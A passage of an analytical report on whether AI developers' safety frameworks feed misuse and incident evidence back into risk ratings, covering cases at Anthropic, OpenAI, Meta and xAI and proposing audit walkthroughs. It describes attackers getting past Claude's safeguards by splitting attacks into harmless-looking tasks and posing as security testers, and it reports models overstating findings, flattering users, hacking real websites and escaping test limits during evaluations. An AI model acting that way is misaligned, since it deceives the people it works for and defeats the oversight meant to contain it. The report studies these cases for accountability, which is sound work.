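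The company in the extortion case could likewise commit to sending the risk owner any confirmed misuse case that contradicts a figure in its risk model, and require the owner, within 30 days, to revise the figure or record a reason for keeping it. Attackers would learn nothing useful from this commitment, and it would not identify any customer.

This answers the concerns about detection and privacy well, but it doesn't remove the legal exposure, since a company that makes a precise commitment can be found to have broken it. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may make companies liable, and argue that this liability reflects the accountability frameworks should provide. Whether that persuades a company probably depends on what its competitors do. A developer that commits to a 30-day review takes on a risk that a developer with a vaguer framework avoids, and gains very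 little in the current ratings.

Publishing a process is also only a promise to follow it. To show that it does, a company has to disclose something about real cases, even if only how many reached the risk owner and how many led to a change. These counts would reveal little about detection methods. The company could give an auditor confidential access to the cases themselves.

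## Do the scores match what developers did with the evidence they had?

The scores partly match what developers did. In the best-documented cases, developers who found customers misusing their models banned accounts and improved detection. This fits SaferAI's finding that companies promise more on monitoring safeguards than on reconsidering risks. The clearest changes to risk ratings followed failures in a company's own systems or tests. But the public record is thin, and most of the detail comes from Anthropic.

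### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

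The group's method resembles the one in the invented extortion case. Its software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and its operators told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They avoided detection until their sustained activity exposed them.

Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and notified authorities and affected organisations. It disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November, about two months after detection, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported 'AI-orchestrated cyber espionage' campaign using Claude* (2025).

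The investigation produced figures that a risk model could use. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, finding and exploiting a weakness took Claude one to four hours and a human two to ten minutes of work. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so the group had to check its results. The figures measure how much labour the model took over, but not how many break-ins would have failed without it, since a well-resourced state group could have used more people instead.

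Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It also writes that the attack pattern now informs its "cyber harm policy frameworks", but doesn't name those frameworks or describe any change to them. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic won praise for its openness, but that critics wanted more technical detail so others could verify its claims.

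### Did the case reach Anthropic's risk assessments?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold that the misuse case could have changed. Anthropic explains most of its revisions up to May 2026 on its policy page, and none of those explanations cites a misuse case. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research because readers had found the wording unclear. Its reasoning for version 3.0 is in a separate post.

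Anthropic has tied a revision to a specific event before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The change loosened the rule, but outsiders could see what had prompted it and judge whether the reason was good enough.

The February 2026 Risk Report, the first under version 3 of the policy, has chapters on four risks: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and known and novel chemical or biological weapons. It has no chapter on misuse for cyberattacks. Anthropic explains that it deals with lower legal thresholds in separate documents and reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats. About 30 attempted intrusions fall far short of that level of harm.

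The report's format would suit a feedback loop. Each of the four chapters has a heading for safeguards that changed since the previous report, and the chapter on known weapons lists threat intelligence among the safeguards. The report therefore has an obvious place for a misuse case involving biology, but not for a cyber case.

Anthropic kept the same four risks in its second report, published in August 2026. Cyber incidents nevertheless drove more of the changes than anything else, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on how the report treats cybersecurity. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) finds it odd to leave cyber risks out. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice. Anthropic had issued version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling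 Policy* (2026) on 8 July, but in August ai.rud.is still found no cyber threshold in the policy.

GTG-1002 is more likely to have affected the Frontier Compliance Framework, which does have cyber thresholds. Anthropic updated that framework in March 2026, four months after disclosing the campaign. It also used the framework, together with the Responsible Scaling Policy, to assess the overall risk from its model Mythos 5. It is not established whether GTG-1002 influenced the thresholds. A reference to the case beside a revised threshold or probability would settle the question.

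### What Anthropic learned from later misuse

The case became more important as other attackers adopted the same approach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic reports that the approach it documented in November 2025 has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals acting alone. Anyone can now download tools that reproduce much of the software behind this approach.

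A risk model should reflect this in the number of groups able to attempt an attack. If the spread of such tools doubled the number of groups in the invented extortion case, the estimate would rise from five successful attacks a year to ten, with the AI model and every other assumption unchanged. Better classifiers might stop some of those attacks, but the company would need the new estimate to know how many they have to stop.

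Anthropic writes that it strengthened its safeguards in response to each of the cyber cases. To find patterns across cases, it also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers and expanded its detection of high-risk behaviour. It concluded that the way attackers coordinate AI tools now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than their technical skill does. A risk model that sorts attackers by skill would therefore misclassify some dangerous groups.

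Evidence from use also helped change a company-wide data policy at Anthropic, which is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. According to ai.rud.is, the company had seen attackers use stolen accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them, and had caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. In one of the cases Anthropic published in September, an attacker used a stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

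Outsiders can follow part of how this change came about. By April 2026 Anthropic had completed an internal report on how new data retention rules could improve its safeguards, and by August it had given a reason based on real attacks. The change is a drawback for customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, and ai.rud.is expects some in highly regulated industries to leave. The change improves detection, the first step of the loop, but doesn't by itself revise a risk estimate.

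### The missing filters that changed a risk rating

Anthropic revised a risk rating after a safeguard failed in use. From May 2025 until April 2026, outside contractors who gave feedback on its models worked without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. According to ai.rud.is, this affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged.

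Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. Excluding red-teaming, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed the gap in the Risk Report of 14 August and raised its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low.

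This case comes closest of those here to a complete feedback loop. Anthropic found that a safeguard had failed, corrected a published estimate that depended on it, and explained why, although no known harm had occurred. But it was slow to find the problem. The filters had already been missing for about nine months when it published its first rating in February.

This evidence was also easier to act on than GTG-1002. Anthropic could establish that a filter was off without judging how skilled an attacker was or what the attacker could have done without Claude. And the failure concerned a risk that already had a chapter and a rating.

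### OpenAI's misuse reports and a threshold for calling the police

OpenAI's regular reports on malicious use are good evidence that the company finds misuse and acts on it. But publishing them regularly doesn't show whether the company's capability assessments draw on the cases they describe.

OpenAI could cite a case in a Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report and state what the case changed. A cyber case could affect an existing threshold or the estimate of how well a safeguard works, but there is no such threshold for influence operations.

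The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet includes other incidents in which OpenAI's response is easier to follow. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o worldwide because it found, after release, that the update made the model too flattering. OpenAI also told the institute that since GPT-5.3 it has run new mental health tests before releases, and that it builds lessons from incidents into its response plans.

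The 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, shows how a finding can reach decision-makers without leading to adequate action. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. The company allegedly rejected the recommendation and only banned the account, eight months before the attack. It said the account had not met its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan". The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI didn't detect, and later killed eight people.

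OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. The company made its criteria for referring users to the police more flexible and committed to a direct point of contact with Canadian law enforcement. OpenAI therefore changed a threshold because of evidence from use, but only after severe harm. The case is not evidence that OpenAI revised a capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework, because the threshold it changed was for contacting the police.

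If the reports are accurate, the employees detected the danger, analysed it and passed on their concerns. OpenAI would have scored well on those steps but still failed to prevent the harm. A rater who checked only whether the company had monitoring and escalation procedures would miss that failure.

### Has Meta added a threat scenario because of misuse?

Meta is the most interesting company to test because Stelling and colleagues give it 75% for feeding new risks back into its framework, three times the next-highest score. But it is unclear whether Meta has ever added a threat scenario because of something it saw while its models were in use.

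The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with describing in more detail how it identifies risks and models threats, and with provisions on loss of control over AI. These are improvements, but a new scenario would count as learning from use only if it were linked to a misuse case or an observed pattern.

Meta now has a better opportunity to collect such evidence. The institute assessed Meta's flagship model, Muse Spark. Its weights are not public, unlike those of Meta's earlier Llama models, so Meta should be able to see more of what people do with it.

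The grading sheet's incident for Meta involves a different kind of risk. New Mexico alleged in court filings unsealed in January 2026 that Meta's leadership had allowed minors to use romantic companion chatbots despite repeated warnings from staff. Meta called the account inaccurate and said it relied on selected documents. If the allegation is true, staff passed on a finding and management overruled it. But the case is weak evidence about Meta's promise to add catastrophic threat scenarios, because the harm falls outside that part of its framework.

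### How xAI responded to abuse of Grok

xAI provides a case from the bottom of the ratings. In early January 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, people used xAI's model Grok to create sexualised images of real people on a large scale. Researchers estimated that it produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children.

The company first responded publicly on 4 January by warning users that they would face consequences for making illegal content. On 15 January it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Investigators then found that people could still create such images in the separate Grok app and share them on X.

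xAI thus changed a safeguard within eleven days of its first statement, but left another route to the same harm open. A review that started from the harm, and asked how else someone could cause it, might well have identified the app.

It is not established that xAI changed its framework because of the incident. The version that the institute's reviewers graded in the summer predates it. A revision would not necessarily be expected, since safety frameworks focus on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. However, the institute criticises xAI for having no procedure that connects a breach of its thresholds to a deployment decision, and that weakness would matter even in a case the framework covered.

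### Incidents during testing

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a separate case because the evidence came from testing an unreleased model. OpenAI's response was unusually broad, though it did not attribute the response solely to the breach. The company isolated its research systems, extended its monitoring, paused some training, and announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework.

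The rewrite could turn the lesson into a lasting rule, but the announcement alone doesn't show which thresholds or procedures will change. A useful revision would state when a model under test must lose internet access, who must be told if it escapes its limits, and what must happen before training resumes.

The incident also prompted Anthropic, a competitor, to review transcripts of its own tests. The review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its failure, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. It uncovered incidents at Anthropic, the earliest from April. Casar's office objects that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught them. thezvi makes a similar criticism, noting that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked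 real websites in three incidents.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, soon produced more evidence. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times using several models, with normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet, according to ai.rud.is. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

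Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from very low to low. It published the new rating less than three weeks after the tests ended, even though the Risk Report otherwise covered events only up to 15 July. In the system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic confirms the change and attributes it to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

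Anthropic responded quickly, but the change was limited. It raised the rating as a precaution and kept its original reasoning, which it acknowledged probably still supported "very low". It also used the labels loosely. In the June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had already written that its assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low", so a reader who relied on the labels alone could easily misdate the change.

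### The cases against the scores

The table compares each case with Stelling and colleagues' score for how well the company feeds new risks back and the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 grade for the company's safety framework. "Not established" means it is unclear whether anything changed.

| Case | Source of evidence | Change to safeguards or procedures | Change to a risk rating, threshold or framework | Feeding new risks back | Framework grade |
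|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: GTG-1002 | Customer use | Account bans, better classifiers | Not established | 10% | B- |
| Anthropic: stolen accounts and keys | Customer use | Move towards 30-day data retention | Not established | 10% | B- |
| Anthropic: missing biological filters | Contractor use | Gap ended in April 2026 | February risk rating raised from very low to low | 10% | B- |
| OpenAI: malicious-use reports | Customer use | Disruption of malicious use | Not established | 10% | C+ |
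| OpenAI: Tumbler Ridge | Customer use | More flexible police referrals | Referral threshold changed, but no established change to the framework | 10% | C+ |
| Meta: new threat scenarios | Customer use | Not established | Not established | 75% | C- |
| xAI: Grok images | Customer use | Limits on image editing on X | Not established | 0% | D |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Testing | Isolated research systems, more monitoring, training pause | Framework rewrite announced | 10% | C+ |
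| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests | Testing | Review of past test transcripts | Misalignment rating raised from very low to low | 10% | B- |

Anthropic's practice looks better than one of its scores. SaferAI gives its framework 0% for finding new risks after release, yet the company's Threat Intelligence team identified a new way of running cyberattacks and followed its spread for nearly a year. Anthropic's 10% for feeding new risks back is harder to dispute, because GTG-1002 isn't known to have led to a revised risk model. The missing filters don't contradict that score either, because the criterion covers new risks and the filters were for a known one.

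xAI's incomplete fix seems to fit its low scores, but the framework was never designed for that kind of harm. Meta's high score remains untested.

These cases can't establish a correlation between scores and behaviour. If a rater ranked three companies at random, the ranking would exactly match the order of their behaviour one time in six. The cases also differ in severity, in how much the companies disclosed, and in whether a framework covered the harm, so even a larger set would be hard to rank fairly.

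Companies also choose much of what outsiders can examine. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. This sample probably overstates how often the company learns something important from a case, and outsiders can't tell from it how many routine cases ended with a ban. When a company publishes no investigations, outsiders have to rely on journalists, courts and researchers, who are more likely to notice harm than a quiet improvement.

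A framework's wording may also be a poor guide to what a company will do. thezvi expects leading developers to work around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat a model that seems obviously dangerous as if it had crossed a threshold even when it hasn't. If he is right, a company could respond well to misuse without the process SaferAI looks for, or have that process and avoid doing what it requires.

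Finally, outside raters can't tell an unpublished change from no change. After GTG-1002, Anthropic may have revised an internal estimate of how many groups can carry out such attacks, or it may only have improved its classifiers. Publishing a long report doesn't remove this uncertainty. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic described specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring only in the unredacted version of its August report, so some of what it has learned may be in passages the public cannot read.

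## What access would let an outsider check the loop?

An outsider would need to follow real misuse cases through the company, from the first alert to the decision about the framework. Financial auditors use a similar method, called a walkthrough test, to learn how a company handles its transactions. The auditor follows a transaction from its origin until it appears in the financial statements, according to *Which of the following most accurately describes the process of a walkthrough?*, a UWorld practice question for accountants.

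Ciferi's *What is a walkthrough test?* explains that the auditor picks only one transaction because the aim is to understand the process. Separate tests check whether the process works every time. In about half the files Ciferi had reviewed, the walkthrough was the weakest section because the team had copied the previous year's description without tracing a real transaction. A flow chart of how misuse findings reach the risk owner would be equally weak evidence.

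Auditors also look for transactions that never entered the books. *AS 2110*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, lists as one source of error information systems that fail to capture transactions accurately. The equivalent at an AI developer is an investigation that ends in a ban but is never recorded in the risk register.

To check the loop, the auditor would trace one confirmed misuse finding, then do the same for a sample of others. For each finding, they would read the alert, the investigators' analysis, the message to the risk owner, the risk register entry, and whatever the company changed or published. At each step they would note the date, who decided and what changed. They would also interview the people involved, since a delivered message doesn't prove that anyone acted on it.

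The auditor should draw the sample at random from the enforcement team's list of confirmed misuse, perhaps with additional severe cases. A sample drawn from the risk register would contain only findings that had already reached the risk owner. The auditor can also take each recent change to the framework and look for the evidence behind it.

### An example with 20 findings

Suppose an auditor follows 20 findings at a hypothetical company. Investigators escalated 14 of them to a risk owner. The risk owners compared five of those 14 with the risk model, and two of the five led to a change.

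| What happened to the finding | Findings | Reason recorded | No reason recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators did not escalate it | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| The risk owner received it but did not compare it with the risk model | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| The risk owner compared it and changed nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The risk owner compared it and made a change | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 17 | 3 |

It may be right that only one finding in ten changed anything. Five of the six findings that investigators didn't pass on might concern ordinary fraud, which the framework doesn't cover. Seven of the nine that risk owners set aside might involve a method they had already reviewed. The three they reviewed without making a change might match the existing estimate. If the risk model already assumes that one group in four reaches critical systems, another group with that success rate is no reason to revise it.

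A much higher figure could even be a bad sign, because a company that revised its risk model after 15 of 20 findings would either have started with a poor model or be overreacting to single cases.

The three findings without a recorded reason are the failures. Two of them had reached a risk owner, and nobody can explain why they went no further. The auditor should also look at the dates. If investigators banned accounts within two days but risk owners typically took 74 days to decide, customers used the model for more than two months under safeguards that might have been too weak.

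A sample of 20 findings is small, but it is much more likely to reveal a problem than a single case. Suppose one in ten of the company's findings disappears without explanation. An auditor who followed one finding would have a 90% chance of missing the problem, compared with about 12% (0.9^20) for an auditor who followed 20.

Even a large sample includes only misuse that the company noticed, so someone has to stage attacks to test detection. METR has done this with the systems that monitor AI agents inside two companies. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses. A similar test of how a company monitors its customers would complement the walkthrough.

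### How much access this takes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide. For each level, the table gives the access that matters most for the loop, the paper's rough cost estimate, and its January 2026 assessment of when the level would be feasible.

| Level | Duration | Access to the organisation | Cost | Feasible |
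|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, company statements, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Past incidents, escalation logs, decision records, interviews across teams | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
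| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-2 is the first level that would give an auditor the evidence needed for a walkthrough. At AAL-1, an auditor could learn who is supposed to receive a misuse finding, but would largely have to take the company's word that the finding reaches them. At AAL-2, the auditor reads the escalation logs and decision records and asks staff how they actually make decisions. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose negligence, as well as gaps between policy and practice in the areas the auditor examines. Many broken loops probably result from such failures rather than from deliberate concealment.

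An AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't deceiving them. If the company removed embarrassing cases from the list before the auditor drew the sample, the walkthrough could look excellent. An AAL-3 auditor would be more likely to notice, because they could examine any system and watch major decisions as they happen. AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the company pay the auditor.

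Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also want audit conclusions to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, and serious incidents to trigger new reviews. For instance, a walkthrough done before a company reorganised its misuse team would be weak evidence of how the loop works afterwards. Staff at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SaferAI contributed to the paper, and some of these organisations now do such assessments, which gives them an interest in demand for that work.

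### Checking the procedure or the conclusion

An auditor can check procedure, meaning whether the company followed its own rules, or substance, meaning whether it reached the right conclusion. In the example, an auditor checking procedure would accept 17 findings and question three. An auditor checking substance would reopen some of the 17 and might discover that one of the "repeats" involved a much better tool.

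Of the audits promised in current frameworks, Anthropic's yearly review checks procedure and OpenAI's audits cover only security controls.

Anthropic's revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons shows why the difference between auditing procedure and auditing substance matters. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said in its August report that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. An auditor checking procedure would confirm that the right people approved the change and that Anthropic logged it, while one checking substance would ask what evidence justified raising the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body, can now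 demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web found that it had not asked for one.

METR has already reviewed the substance of some of these reports. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that this section of Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that a survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. A reviewer could raise the same objection to an estimate based on twelve break-ins by one group.

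For an earlier review of a pilot risk report, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. It tried to mark where its conclusions relied on this material. Reviewers of a misuse chapter could work the same way, though they would also need the case files to check whether the company had left anything out.

### What the law requires, and who sees the results

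The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers monitoring after release, assessments of a company's framework, updates to model reports, and serious incidents. The code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* notes, but companies that sign it accept its commitments.

According to the summary in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, monitoring after release should feed back into a company's ongoing risk analysis under the code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that companies choose how much risk they accept but must define it in advance, so that they can't adjust it before a release decision. If a misuse case raises a company's risk estimate, the company therefore can't respond by simply accepting more risk.

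Most of this evidence goes to regulators. Companies must send a model report to the EU's AI Office before placing a model on the market, and they must report serious incidents within set deadlines, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. They must also update the model report, which matters because many misuse cases will occur after the AI Office has received the first version. Raters can see these documents only if the company or the office publishes them.

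According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also wants companies to track relevant information before a serious incident happens, because that information is easily lost. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies less afraid to record that an old estimate was wrong, though act legal doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

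California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 share several requirements (DLA Piper, 2026). Developers must publish a framework and follow it, and publish transparency reports. They must also send state officials their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. Raters can therefore read the frameworks and transparency reports, but the documents most likely to show whether a finding changed a risk assessment go to the state.

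Illinois' SB 315 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a justification for such changes within 30 days. Specific reasons would help raters considerably, but a lenient regulator might accept a justification as vague as "to reflect lessons learned."

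From 2028, Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks compliance with the law and assesses the developer's internal controls. This is mainly an audit of procedure, but an auditor could reasonably use a walkthrough of misuse findings to assess the controls if the framework commits the developer to a loop. Without that commitment, the auditor may have nothing to check the findings against.

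Developers must post a summary of the audit and a redacted report, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The state's own report will include only aggregated incident information and must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

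| Rules | Who receives the non-public evidence | What raters can read |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | What the company or the office publishes |
| California's SB 53 | State officials | Framework and transparency reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | State officials | Framework and transparency reports |
| Illinois' SB 315 | State officials and, from 2028, the auditor | The same, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report |

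Illinois law could also let an investigator pursue a warning that has gone unanswered, if it covers the risk in question. Davis Wright Tremaine describes an anonymous reporting process in which employees receive monthly updates and the company's officers and directors receive quarterly summaries.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have granted so far

On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to carry out this pledge.

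In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR access to its internal systems, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted content.

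METR therefore has much of the access a walkthrough needs, but it cannot see customer data or legally privileged information. Misuse files consist largely of customers' conversations, and a company's lawyers may handle the most serious cases. METR might be able to follow a finding from the risk owner onwards but not check the investigators' analysis. Anthropic could reduce the problem by preparing case summaries without names or conversations, though METR would then have to trust those summaries.

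Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. The chapter matters to the loop because the missing filters led Anthropic to raise its risk rating for known weapons. SecureBio could check whether the new rating fits the evidence, but it would need Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

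Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. One difference is that Anthropic, unlike a bank, chooses who examines it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls well short of the September pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. The assignments are:

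- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire will study models' inner workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The two also have a preliminary agreement on a second test, of OpenAI's monitoring.
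- Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training.

These first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so none tracks how customer misuse affects the Preparedness Framework. thezvi adds that none checks whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may come closest to checking the loop in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to examine how test results inform release decisions, although this would not cover evidence from customer use.

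The terms would also make a walkthrough difficult. Apollo may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, and its access covers only agreed models, periods and questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo may therefore never interview an investigator whose finding was not acted on. OpenAI may not withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but it can limit which supporting evidence Apollo publishes.

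Lawsuits may give outsiders more information. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI's internal records of those incidents could become evidence, but a lawsuit is a slow and unpredictable way to learn whether a company revises its risk models.

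### What a developer could publish now

A developer doesn't need to wait for an auditor. It could safely publish a few items:

- **A dated change log that names the kind of evidence behind each revision.** The categories could be customer misuse, a failed safeguard, a test result, an event at another company, or a change in the law. An entry might read: "3 March: cyber threshold lowered after one confirmed case of customer misuse."
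- **Counts for each stage.** The company would state how many findings it confirmed, escalated, compared with a risk model and acted on, and how many it closed without a recorded reason.
- **The usual time from confirming a finding to deciding what to do about it.** A single median for the year would be enough to show whether decisions take days or months.
- **The job title of the person who decides.** Google DeepMind could do this in one line, in place of "appropriate governance function".

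If a company reported exactly one biological misuse case in a quarter, the people behind it might realise that the company had caught them. To avoid this, the company could report yearly totals or write "fewer than five".

The change log would take the least extra work, since California's law already requires large developers to justify material changes to their safety frameworks. Naming the kind of evidence behind each change would add only a few words to each entry.

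Some individual cases may also be safe to publish once the company has fixed the weakness. According to The Next Web, Claude reviewed an incident that Anthropic had redacted from its August report, rated it important, and concluded that the company could publish it in some form.
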